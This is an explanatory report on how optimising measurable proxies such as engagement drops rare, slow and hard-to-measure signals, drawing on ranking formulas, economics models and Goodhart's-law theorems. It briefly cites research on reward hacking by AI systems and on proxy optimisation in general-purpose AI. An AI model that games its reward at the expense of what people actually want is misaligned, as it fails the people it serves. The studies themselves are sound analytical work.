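# How optimising measurable proxies filters out rare, slow and hard-to-measure signals

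## Proxy metrics and the signals they can lose

A proxy metric is a number that an organisation collects in place of something it cares about more but cannot record as easily. Video services count minutes watched, call centres time their calls, and chatbot companies gather thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Proxy metrics affect much of what people see online, because recommender systems, the software that selects posts, videos and news stories for each user, mostly rank items by their predicted score on a proxy. Anything the proxy omits has no direct influence on the ranking, so it can shrink or disappear from a service even when the staff, users and owners would all prefer to keep it.

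The *target* is what the designers or users of a system want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. A news app's target, for example, might be that readers come away well informed. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that stands in for the target, such as clicks on headlines. The *optimiser* is whatever pushes the proxy up. It may be a ranking model, a training process that adjusts a chatbot towards answers people rate highly, or a product team that uses no machine learning and simply releases whichever design raises a number. A *signal* is any evidence about the target that the system could in principle use, including evidence that nobody currently collects.

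### From star ratings to predicted clicks

Early recommender systems relied on users' ratings, a signal fairly close to the target. In the mid-1990s GroupLens, a filter for the discussion forum Usenet, asked readers to rate each post with a single keystroke, and predicted a reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix's early system used star ratings in the same way. *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a September 2020 workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that most people would not rate every post or film, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, which users produce anyway. By the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories from a reader's click history.

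Clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent watching all come under the heading of *engagement*, meaning a recorded action on an item. Engagement-based ranking puts items in order by a weighted sum of the actions a user is likely to take on them. For every candidate post, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will click, reply and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

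score = (weight of a click × chance of a click) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10 (both numbers are invented), and two posts are candidates for the top of someone's feed.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argumentative post | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 |
| A useful guide | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |

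The argumentative post scores twice as high as the guide, although the user is twice as likely to open the guide. The guide would come first if the weight of a reply were below 2.5. The score doesn't include usefulness, so if the writer made the guide three times as helpful and the two probabilities stayed the same, it would still score 0.30.

Real formulas have the same shape. When Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* described the system as a standard engagement predictor of the kind most major platforms use, and noted that platforms change the weights often. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cited former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen's interpretation of those weights, in which a reply counted as much as 27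 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet. In the code that X published in August 2026, according to Social Media Today, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and reporting the post −234. A reply has therefore gone from 54 times the weight of a like to 10 times.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the 2026 code, points out that these weights multiply the predicted chance that one viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. The claim circulating at the time that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong. Rare actions need large weights to make any difference. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report takes 0.234 off a post's score, while a one-in-ten chance of a like adds 0.05.

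The choice of actions matters as much as the weights. An earlier release of X's code, in January 2026, listed the user actions the algorithm predicts when it scores a post. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reproduced the list: likes, replies, reposts, quotes, clicks, video views, shares, time spent on the post and new follows, with blocks, mutes and reports among those that count against the post. These are all things a user does within the app, and none is a judgement that the post was accurate or helped anyone. Ziv Epstein, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote a study of X's feed, told 404 Media that the feed is optimised for engagement "like a lot of these social media algorithms" (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

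The two-term sum is a simplification. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments, including scores for an item's quality. The paper is the best public source on how platforms do this. It came out of an eight-hour meeting at which eighteen people representing seven large content-ranking platforms, three universities and one institute, together with former employees of an eighth platform, debated 20 draft propositions about ranking. The organisers then added the public evidence they could find on each one, much of it from leaked Facebook documents. Claims backed by a document or a published experiment deserve more trust than those that rest on participants' memories of private tests, which outsiders can't check. Several of the paper's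 authors worked at LinkedIn or Pinterest, and the group says it sees "much unrealized potential" in signals other than engagement.

### Four levels at which a metric can be the objective

The common charge that a platform maximises engagement is ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can adopt a metric as its objective, and the charge can be true at one level but not another.

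| Level | What it decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What management asks a team or the whole firm to raise | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that break the rules |
| Holdback goal | Whether a team's work over 6 to 12 months did any good, judged against users who never received the new features | Change in views, daily users or quality |
| Launch test | Whether to release one change, after an experiment of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
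| Ranking formula | Which item a user sees next | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

In a launch test, or A/B test, the company gives a change to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. In a holdback, the company gives the change to most users but withholds it from a group for months or years to measure the change's long-run effect.

In two trials in 2026, jurors heard evidence about whether Meta, which owns Instagram, treated time spent on its apps as a goal or as a proxy. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman alleged that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child. *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning* (Block and Sulkin, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive telling the jury that he was "not trying to maximize the amount of time people spend every month". He also said it was a misconception that more time on the apps is better for Meta's bottom line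 regardless of harm to users, according to *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (WSKG, 2026). The plaintiff's lawyer responded with company documents, described in *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026). One, from 2022, set out "milestones" for average time on Instagram to grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that milestones are expectations, not goals, and that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram was doing against competitors such as TikTok. *Mark Zuckerberg deposition examines Meta's knowledge of teen social media risks* (Gupta) reports that, in a deposition shown to jurors in New Mexico, he had acknowledged that time spent was "one of the major engagement goals" in earlier years and said that the company had moved to other measures since 2017.

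Nearly all of this concerns the company goal. Even if Zuckerberg is right about that goal, Meta could still use launch tests to reject changes that cut time spent, and its feed formula could still reward predicted watch time. Conversely, a firm might set its managers a target for minutes while its ranking formula gave heavy weight to users' survey responses. Anyone judging such a claim needs to know the metric at each of the four levels, since very little can be inferred about the others from an assurance about one.

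### Rare, slow and hard-to-measure signals

Proxy metrics lose some kinds of evidence more easily than others. A *rare signal* comes from so few people or cases that it barely moves an average. For example, a restaurant serves 200 diners, and one has an allergic reaction because the menu did not mention nuts. If he gives the restaurant one star and the others give it 4.5 on average, his rating lowers the average by less than 0.02. An owner who looks only at the average will miss the most important fact about the menu, even though the diner's rating is in the data.

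A *slow signal* appears only after the period over which the system learns or its owners test it. A language school that compares two textbooks by quiz scores from the first two weeks will learn which is easier to start with. But it will have chosen a textbook before it can see whether students can hold a conversation a year later. Whether a signal is slow depends on the length of the test. An effect that takes four months to appear is too slow for a two-week launch test, but a year-long holdback can detect it.

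Regret, trust and quality of judgement are typical *hard-to-measure signals*, which take a lot of effort to record, are noisy, or are open to dispute. A clinic can log exactly how long every appointment lasts, but to find out whether patients understood the doctor, it would have to ask them, probably more than once. Even then, reasonable people might disagree about what counts as understanding.

These kinds of signals overlap. Regret over a purchase is hard to measure and usually arrives late, and serious harm to a small group of users can be rare, slow and hard to measure. Platforms can capture some of this evidence. *Retention*, whether people choose to come back over weeks, months or years, reflects some slow effects. In an *item-level survey*, users answer a question about one specific item, such as whether a post was worth their time. These measures are also proxies and have gaps. For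 example, retention can miss regret because people sometimes return to things they regret.

### Older names for the problem

Concern about proxies predates recommender systems. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" here means the proxy.) Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. His example was school tests, whose scores reflect achievement fairly well under ordinary teaching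 but poorly when teaching aims to raise them.

In a 1971 speech to marketing executives, Daniel Yankelovich described four steps by which people come to ignore what they can't easily measure. He called this the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War. First, people measure what is easy to measure. Then they disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary value, presume that it is unimportant, and finally say that it does not exist. In 1962, Edward Lansdale, an air force general, reportedly told McNamara that his list of metrics for the war lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. According to the story, McNamara pencilled it in, asked what it was, and erased it because he could not measure it.

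Psychologists and accounting researchers have since studied how this happens in people's thinking. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term *surrogation* for managers' tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for, such as treating a satisfaction score as customer satisfaction itself. Bonuses tied to the measure strengthen this tendency, but it persists without them. A later study found that it can begin when managers merely receive the measure, even if they are told that it counts for no more than any other. Changing incentives alone may therefore not fix the problem.

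### Gaming and omission

Discussions of Goodhart's law often conflate two failures with different causes. In *gaming*, someone who knows how the proxy works raises it in ways that don't help achieve the target. *Omission* is the loss of whatever the proxy leaves out, which happens even when everyone pursues the proxy in good faith.

Knowledge at Wharton distinguishes practitioners who use data to improve their own work from managers who use it to reward and punish. Gaming comes from the rewards and punishments. A police department that studies crime reports to decide where to send its patrol cars is using the numbers for diagnosis, so nobody has a reason to cheat. But omission can still occur, even if nobody falsifies anything. If the residents of one district seldom report crimes, the district will look quiet in the reports and the cars will go elsewhere.

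The invented feed works the same way. A writer who ends every post with "tell me why I'm wrong" to collect replies is gaming the formula. If that writer left and only sincere people remained, posting what they believe, the useful guide would still score 0.30 against 0.60. Imagining that everyone is honest is a quick way to distinguish the two failures, because any loss that remains comes from omission. It also helps in choosing a remedy, since audits, penalties and secrecy about the weights can all reduce gaming but can't recover a signal that was never in the formula. Omission is also harder to notice than gaming because nobody is cheating.

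### Why proxies survive the criticism

Proxies are still useful because they are easy to collect, arrive within seconds and carry real information. As Partnership on AI observes, nobody uses a system that produces no engagement, and that holds whether advertising, subscriptions or charity funds it. Engagement drives recommendations even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC. Clicks are real evidence of what interests people, although in Partnership on AI's account clickbait arises where what people click differs from what they value. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, mostly from long experiments comparing it with roughly chronological feeds. This counts in favour of the proxy, because people choose over months whether to come back. Any argument for dropping engagement altogether has to account for this result,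 but defending the proxy still requires showing that what it omits does not matter much.

That can only be settled case by case, and an audit can take the questions in a fixed order. The auditor first writes down the target, the proxy and the optimiser, and predicts what optimisation will do to whatever the proxy omits. This step takes the least effort and needs no data, and there is a theorem on the question. Next, the auditor checks for rare signals that averages hide, and then whether the tests ran long enough, on enough people, to show slow or faint effects. After that, the auditor compares what users do with their stated preferences, meaning what they say they want when asked. The last check is whether the system is shaping the data it learns from. The same checks apply to chatbots that companies train on user ratings, and to targets for speed, cost and sentiment in workplaces and public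 services. The auditor chooses a repair only after all the checks, because a longer test will not recover a signal that nobody records.

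## Predict what optimisation does to whatever the metric omits

The auditor can do the first check on paper. They list everything that matters about the service, mark what the metric includes, and ask whether each remaining item competes with the measured ones for attention, time or money. Items that compete will probably decline as the proxy rises, but the rest may be safe even though nobody measures them.

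Take the news app whose owners want well-informed readers and measure clicks on headlines. An invented list for it might begin like this:

| What matters | In the metric? | What it competes for | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines that interest readers | Yes | Places on the home screen | Rises |
| Reports from the town council | No | Places on the home screen, reporters' hours | Shrinks |
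| Checking facts before publication | No | Reporters' hours | Shrinks |
| Pages that load quickly | No | Engineers' hours, but fast pages also bring clicks | Holds or rises |

The third column matters most. Loading speed isn't in the metric, but clicks depend on it, so a team that wants clicks has a reason to keep pages fast. A council report takes up screen space that a more popular story could fill.

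### A model of the trade-off

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition mathematically. In the model, the world has L attributes that people care about. Utility, a number for how good the overall state is, rises whenever any attribute rises. The proxy depends on only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. A shared constraint, such as money, attention or screen space, limits the possible combinations. Once the system reaches that limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The optimiser gradually changes the state until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

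They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose the process has settled while one omitted attribute, say council reports, is still above its minimum. The optimiser could cut council reports slightly without lowering the proxy, because the proxy doesn't contain them. The cut would leave some room under the constraint, which the optimiser could use to raise a measured attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state can't have been final. The argument holds however much readers value council reports.

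The authors add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If utility is the sum of the attributes, and the attributes can add up to at most 20, then every state at the limit has a utility of 20, including one where all the omitted attributes are at zero. Showing that anyone is worse off requires further assumptions.

### Early gains and later losses

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommender system's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space in the interface. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, when diversity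 and well-being are high.

A reader can follow the example by hand by assuming that the two measured attributes are equal, the two omitted attributes are equal, and the minimum is zero.

| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises from 16 to 20 as the proxy rises from 2 to 10, then falls back to 16 over the next four points of proxy. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 but lowers utility by almost 2 points.

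This happens because the constraint uses squares, so the higher the measured attributes already are, the more the omitted ones must fall for each further gain. At the start, a small increase in the measured pair lowers the omitted pair by only a seventh as much. By the middle row the omitted pair falls by the same amount, and when the measured attributes reach 7 it falls by seven times as much.

Early gains therefore don't show that further optimisation is safe. A launch test near the start would show the proxy rising, and even a thorough study of all four attributes would show users better off. Both results would be correct, but neither would justify moving the measured attributes from 5 to 7. An auditor who can measure an omitted attribute even roughly should check how much of it the last few changes removed per unit of proxy gained, and whether that amount is growing.

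Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes, and utility eventually fell below its starting level each time, so choosing a better pair would not have helped the designers. In their model, utility also need not rise before it falls. In the worst case, the optimiser greatly reduces an omitted attribute to raise a measured one slightly, and the only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch the optimiser off immediately.

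### How large the loss can be

In the worked example utility ends at 14.14 because nothing can fall below zero, but Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss can be as large as you like. The first is that, for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. (The set of possible states at or above each level is compact.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. How low it must be depends on the level of utility you choose, but for any level, however bad, a low enough minimum means that full optimisation will end at or below it. This holds for every proxy that omits an attribute and every method of optimising it.

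The plain-sum example fails the first condition because one attribute can replace another without limit at no loss. Diminishing returns usually make the condition hold. A tenth hour of videos in a day adds less than the first, and the sleep it displaces is worth more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds under three assumptions. For each attribute, the benefit of another unit relative to the resources it uses must never rise, and must shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. The attributes must contribute separately to both utility and the constraint. The resources needed for another unit must never drop below some fixed positive amount.

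An auditor can examine the second condition without mathematics by asking how low each omitted item could go before something else stopped it. A law requiring captions on every video would set a minimum for that kind of accessibility, whatever the service optimises. Nothing similar protects the news app's council reports, so they could fall to zero.

### Workers with several tasks

Economists had already reached a similar conclusion about people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studied a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure well. In earlier models, where the worker had only one task, pay affected how hard people worked, but with several tasks it also affects what they work on. One of the paper's examples was the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while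 opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach the basic skills that tests cover.

For a test that measures basic skills without error, their formula for the best bonus comes down to this:

bonus per unit of basic skills = value of that unit − (value of a unit of higher-order thinking × units of it displaced)

The last term is how much teaching of higher-order thinking a teacher gives up to provide one more unit of basic skills. Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 1 and one of higher-order thinking is worth 2 (invented numbers).

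| Effect of one more unit of basic skills on higher-order thinking | Best bonus |
|---|---|
| No effect | 1 |
| Half a unit less | 0 |
| Half a unit more | 2 |

If basic skills displaced more than half a unit, the best bonus would be negative, meaning the school should penalise high scores. In the last row, teaching the basics makes the rest easier to teach, so the bonus should exceed what the basic skills are worth by themselves. Noisy tests bring the best bonus closer to zero, because they make teachers' pay depend partly on luck.

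Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without them. The contractor has to divide the same hours between punctuality and these other qualities, so any bonus for punctuality would pull all the effort towards it. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus.

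This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and don't mind which task they spend it on. The assumption doesn't hold for software. If a company removed the weight on clicks from its ranking formula, the formula would not start promoting council reports. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the 1991 result to AI systems, but the advice to weaken incentives fits best where the optimiser is a product team or a newsroom.

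In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) set out two ways to encourage a task that is hard to measure. An employer can reward it directly using whatever poor measure exists, or weaken the reward for the task that competes with it. Weakening the reward helps only if the two tasks compete, and how much it helps depends on how strongly they do. A firm can also split the tasks between two people, giving one a strong bonus for the measurable work and the other a weak bonus or none. Splitting a product team this way would help only up to a point, because the two teams' items would still compete for space on the same screen.

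Companies' behaviour broadly fits the theory. In studies that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profits. Their explanation is that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a salaried manager with a sales bonus might neglect it. Among electronics firms, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. These studies compared existing arrangements and were not experiments, so companies may have had other reasons for their choices.

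Holmström also discusses the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He thinks pressure for more aggressive exploration, which produces measurable results, was probably one of the causes. Safety was harder to monitor. A short delay in repairing a backup system can seem to carry almost no risk, so the repair is easy to postpone under pressure.

### Choosing the highest scores also selects errors

In the models so far, the proxy measures some things correctly and ignores others. A proxy can also be a noisy measure of the whole target, so that each score is the true value plus an error. Picking the highest scores then favours large positive errors as well as high true values. The top student in a class is probably good, but was probably also lucky with the questions.

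How much this matters depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how common extreme values are in each. Adult height has light tails, so nobody is three times as tall as the average. In a heavy-tailed distribution such as book sales, a bestseller can sell thousands of times as many copies as a typical title.

Suppose an editor scores articles whose true value is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Most scores are within a point of the true value, but one article in a thousand gets an accidental boost of 100 to 10,000 points, perhaps because a celebrity shares its photograph. If the editor picks the highest-scoring of 100 articles, there is about a 90% chance that none of them was boosted, and the winner will be close to the best available. But if a program picks the ten highest-scoring of 100,000, all ten will almost certainly come from the roughly 100 boosted articles, and their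 average value will be around 5, no better than a random choice. A trial on a few dozen articles would probably have shown an almost perfect match between scores and values.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out this effect for several distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They assume that the error is independent of the goal (the target, in this report) and examine how the average goal among the top scorers changes as selection becomes stricter.

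| Spread of the goal | Spread of the error | Average goal among the top scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (light tails) | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Even, within fixed limits | Exponential (moderate tail) | Rises, then levels off |
| Even, within fixed limits | Power law (heavy tail) | Rises, then falls back to the average with no selection |
| Power law | Power law | Depends on which tail is heavier |

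None of these cases leads to unlimited harm. To produce unlimited harm, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had to let the error depend on the goal, so that the worst items have the most erratic scores. Suppose fraudulent articles usually flop but occasionally spread enormously, while honest ones attract steady interest. Even if the errors average zero for both kinds, strict selection will fill the top places with fraudulent articles.

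The paper gives a rule of thumb for proxies with heavy-tailed errors. If such a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the cut-off is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply to every proxy. With normal errors, the goal keeps rising however strict the selection. In one example where both the goal and the error followed power laws, harm began only at around the top one in four million.

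El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose designers underestimated how much past viewing influences a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, yet the version with the highest proxy score achieved a satisfaction of 986, when the best available was 56,539. They don't consider this toy example compelling evidence about real services, but it does show that a proxy can correlate well with the goal across all candidates and still select a poor one.

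In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the earlier assumption that error and goal are independent. They found that when both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises without limit as selection becomes stricter. Suppose the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Four-fifths of a top scorer's lead over the average is then real, and one-fifth is error. If better items also tend to have larger errors, with a covariance of 1, the real share falls to five-sevenths.

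Even in this benign case, the correlation between score and goal among the top items shrinks towards zero. A weak correlation at the top of a ranking therefore doesn't show that the ranking does harm.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low. Strict selection then drives the goal to its minimum. This is worse than the return to the average that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found for independent heavy-tailed errors and a goal within fixed limits. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. To predict the damage, an auditor therefore needs to know which items get the large errors, as well as whether the error has a heavy tail.

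No one has established how common the harmful cases are, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the harmful kind is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because milder outcomes require narrow conditions. They also argue that no one can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. Their first claim rests on reasoning about what errors are likely to look like, not on measurements. The second is more persuasive, since no one can tell from a proxy score alone how much of it is error. The practical response is to judge by hand the quality of some items at the very top of the ranking and some a little further down, then compare the two groups. A random sample of all items is less useful here because it will contain hardly any of the extreme errors.

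### When omission does no harm

A benefit that the metric omits is safe while it rises together with the measured ones, as retention did in the long experiments on engagement-based ranking. But they can later start to compete. Shortening a shop's queues pleases customers until the cashiers are so rushed that they stop answering questions.

Omission also does no harm if the constraint doesn't bind. Suppose the recommender in the example began with all four attributes at 3, so that their squares added up to only 36 of the permitted 100. The optimiser could raise the two measured attributes to 6.4 without taking anything from the others, and utility would go from 12 to 18.8. Further optimisation would then reduce diversity and well-being, but even when both reached zero, utility would be 14.14, which is higher than at the start, though below the 20 the service could have reached. A badly run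 service may therefore gain from crude optimisation even if it loses everything the proxy omits.

Weak optimisation limits the damage too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a result called Goldilocks' law, which says that however little information about the true goal goes into a proxy, some proxy improves on current performance if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a company has found that proxy, but it suggests that a metric with a good record needs rechecking when the system optimising it becomes more powerful. A committee that chooses between two page designs each year has far less opportunity to exploit errors in a metric than a model that ranks thousands of posts for every visitor.

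Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems also rely on conditions that a real service may not meet. They assume that the optimiser eventually maximises the proxy, whereas real ranking models make mistakes and real teams run out of ideas or money. They also assume that the omitted attributes don't affect the proxy, but readers who stop trusting a newspaper may in time click on fewer of its stories. The main theorems assume a fixed proxy, but companies often revise theirs, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the objective or limiting changes to the omitted attributes can prevent the loss. Finally, the theorems describe where optimisation ends up but not how long it takes, so the decline could begin soon or not within the service's lifetime.

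For these reasons the paper exercise is better at predicting which way an omitted item will move than how far or how soon. It is most likely to fail because the list is incomplete. In the model all L attributes are already listed, but an auditor has to find them, and people often don't think to mention the ones that nobody has thought to measure. Staff who handle complaints and former users of the service may be able to name some that managers would miss.

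## Check for rare signals lost in averages

A signal can be part of a metric and still barely affect decisions, as with the allergic diner's one-star rating, because an average weights each kind of case by how often it occurs. Suppose the news app's team tests a layout that gives council reports more space, and asks readers to rate the app out of 100. The 1% of readers who follow local politics raise their ratings by 20 points, while everyone else's ratings fall by 0.3. The average changes by 0.01 × 20 − 0.99 × 0.3 = −0.097 points, so the team drops the layout.

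This may be the right decision, since 99 readers lost a little for each one who gained a lot. But the owners can't judge that from the average, because −0.097 looks like a change that nobody cared much about.

### Popular and niche items

A recommender can also fail to discover that such a group exists. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows how this happens in a model with two types of item, popular and niche. On each visit, the system offers a user two items, and the user picks one or neither.

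In the paper's main numerical example, everyone values a popular item at 1. A small fraction of users, p, values a niche item at (1 − p)/p, and everyone else values it at −1, so its average value across all users is zero. Picking neither item is also worth zero. On each visit, a random amount representing things like mood raises or lowers the value of each option, and the user picks the option then worth most.

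Engagement is the chance that the user picks an item, and utility is the average value of whatever they choose. If the two items have values a and b, then:

engagement = (e^a + e^b) / (1 + e^a + e^b)

utility = ln(1 + e^a + e^b)

Two popular items give engagement of 2e/(1 + 2e) = 0.845 and utility of ln(1 + 2e) = 1.86 per visit. Suppose 5 users in every 1,000 love the niche, which means they value a niche item at 199. The table compares the two possible screens on a single visit.

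| | Two popular items | One popular, one niche |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement of a niche user | 0.845 | almost 1 |
| Engagement of any other user | 0.845 | 0.755 |
| Average engagement | 0.845 | 0.756 |
| Utility of a niche user | 1.86 | 199 |
| Utility of any other user | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Average utility | 1.86 | 2.40 |

The mixed screen lowers engagement by about a tenth but raises utility by more than a quarter. Engagement doesn't capture most of the niche users' gain because each pick counts once, however much the user enjoys the item. A niche user's utility rises more than a hundredfold, while their engagement can't exceed 1.

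Besbes and colleagues prove that if the share of niche users, p, is small enough, always showing two popular items gives the highest engagement, even for a platform that cares about future visits. Trying a niche item reduces engagement by about 0.09 of a pick for almost every user. It can add about 0.155 of a pick on each later visit, but only from niche users, so the average gain across all users approaches zero as p does.

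The all-popular policy gives the most engagement only if p, the share of niche users, is below a certain limit. The limit depends on the discount factor, which is the weight of each visit relative to the one before. At 0.99, all visits from now on are together worth 100 times the present one, and the formulas imply a limit of about 0.6%. At 0.9, the limit is between 5% and 6%. A platform that gives more weight to future visits therefore has a reason to look for smaller groups, even if it cares only about engagement.

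Records collected under the all-popular policy can't be used to identify the niche users. When these users see two popular items, they pick one of them 84.5% of the time, exactly like everyone else, so ten times as much of the same data wouldn't help.

### A short trial for every user

The paper compares the all-popular policy with one that first shows everyone one popular item and one niche item. The second policy switches to two popular items once a user's choices suggest that they are less likely than the average user to love the niche. When niche users are very rare and very keen, the switch happens the first time someone doesn't pick the niche item. Other users pick it only 9% of the time, so their trials last 1.1 visits on average, and each trial loses about a tenth of a pick in total.

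The figures below give the change from the all-popular policy as p approaches zero.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the present visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that gives enough weight to future engagement loses almost none overall, because each user goes through the trial only once, while niche users benefit on every later visit.

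The model is stylised, and 53% is not an estimate for any real service. The figure is so large mainly because the model assumes that members of a smaller niche group each enjoy the item more, so the group always adds about 1 to average utility. If 5 users in 1,000 valued a niche item at 10 instead of 199, the same trial would raise utility by about 2%.

The trial has little downside because of other assumptions. A popular item stays on the screen throughout, niche users reveal their tastes almost at once, and nobody's tastes change. There is also only one niche, whereas a real service might have thousands and couldn't test them all on every user.

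Besbes and colleagues also simulated a system that doesn't know these values in advance. In this simulation, the appeal of niche items varied continuously between users. Engagement and utility still conflicted when few users liked the niche items. But the average value of these items was again zero, so those few users had to like them very much.

### Evidence from live services

Engineers use the word *exploration* for showing people items to find out how valuable those items are to them. An ordinary launch test captures the downside of exploration but misses much of the benefit. If users in the test group discover a good new video, the system soon recommends it to the comparison group too, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

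In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues at Google avoided this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only one 5% of the videos, while a comparison group sees only a different 5%. The test group's feed reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it lost its reserved place and competed with all the others. The researchers counted only interactions after that point.

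| Positive interactions a video received | Change in the number of such videos |
|---|---|
| More than 100 in 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 in 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 in 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million in 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million in 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration therefore found videos with very large audiences as well as small ones. The 7-day gap between the groups widened over time because creators in the test group made more successful videos.

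To find out whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each user in a test group for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further as the weeks passed and as the hidden share grew. This is good evidence that removing videos does harm, but the experiment didn't test adding them. Su and colleagues hypothesise that adding videos helps, and they expect the benefit to level off at some point. The count of satisfied users also depends on a model's predictions of how users would answer a survey.

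They then tested exploration directly for six weeks, with 0.3% of traffic in each group. The new ranking model added a random amount to each video's predicted score, and the amount tended to be larger where the model was less certain. Positive interactions with recent videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. The number of topics that users responded to rose by 1.25%, and the number of satisfied daily users also increased.

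Tests on other services have found gains of a similar size or smaller. In *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024), a feed that balanced users' wish to explore against their wish for the familiar raised a measure of enjoyment by 0.09% and daily users by 0.05%. *NEXT* (2026) describes a video recommender that uses a vision-language model to suggest logical follow-ups to what someone has watched. On a platform with about 100 million users, it raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51%. According to the paper, the usual offline tests, which check predictions against past behaviour, penalise new but sensible suggestions.

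These gains are far below the model's 53%, but they don't refute it, because they are averages of measurable proxies across all users. A large benefit to a few people would barely change these averages.

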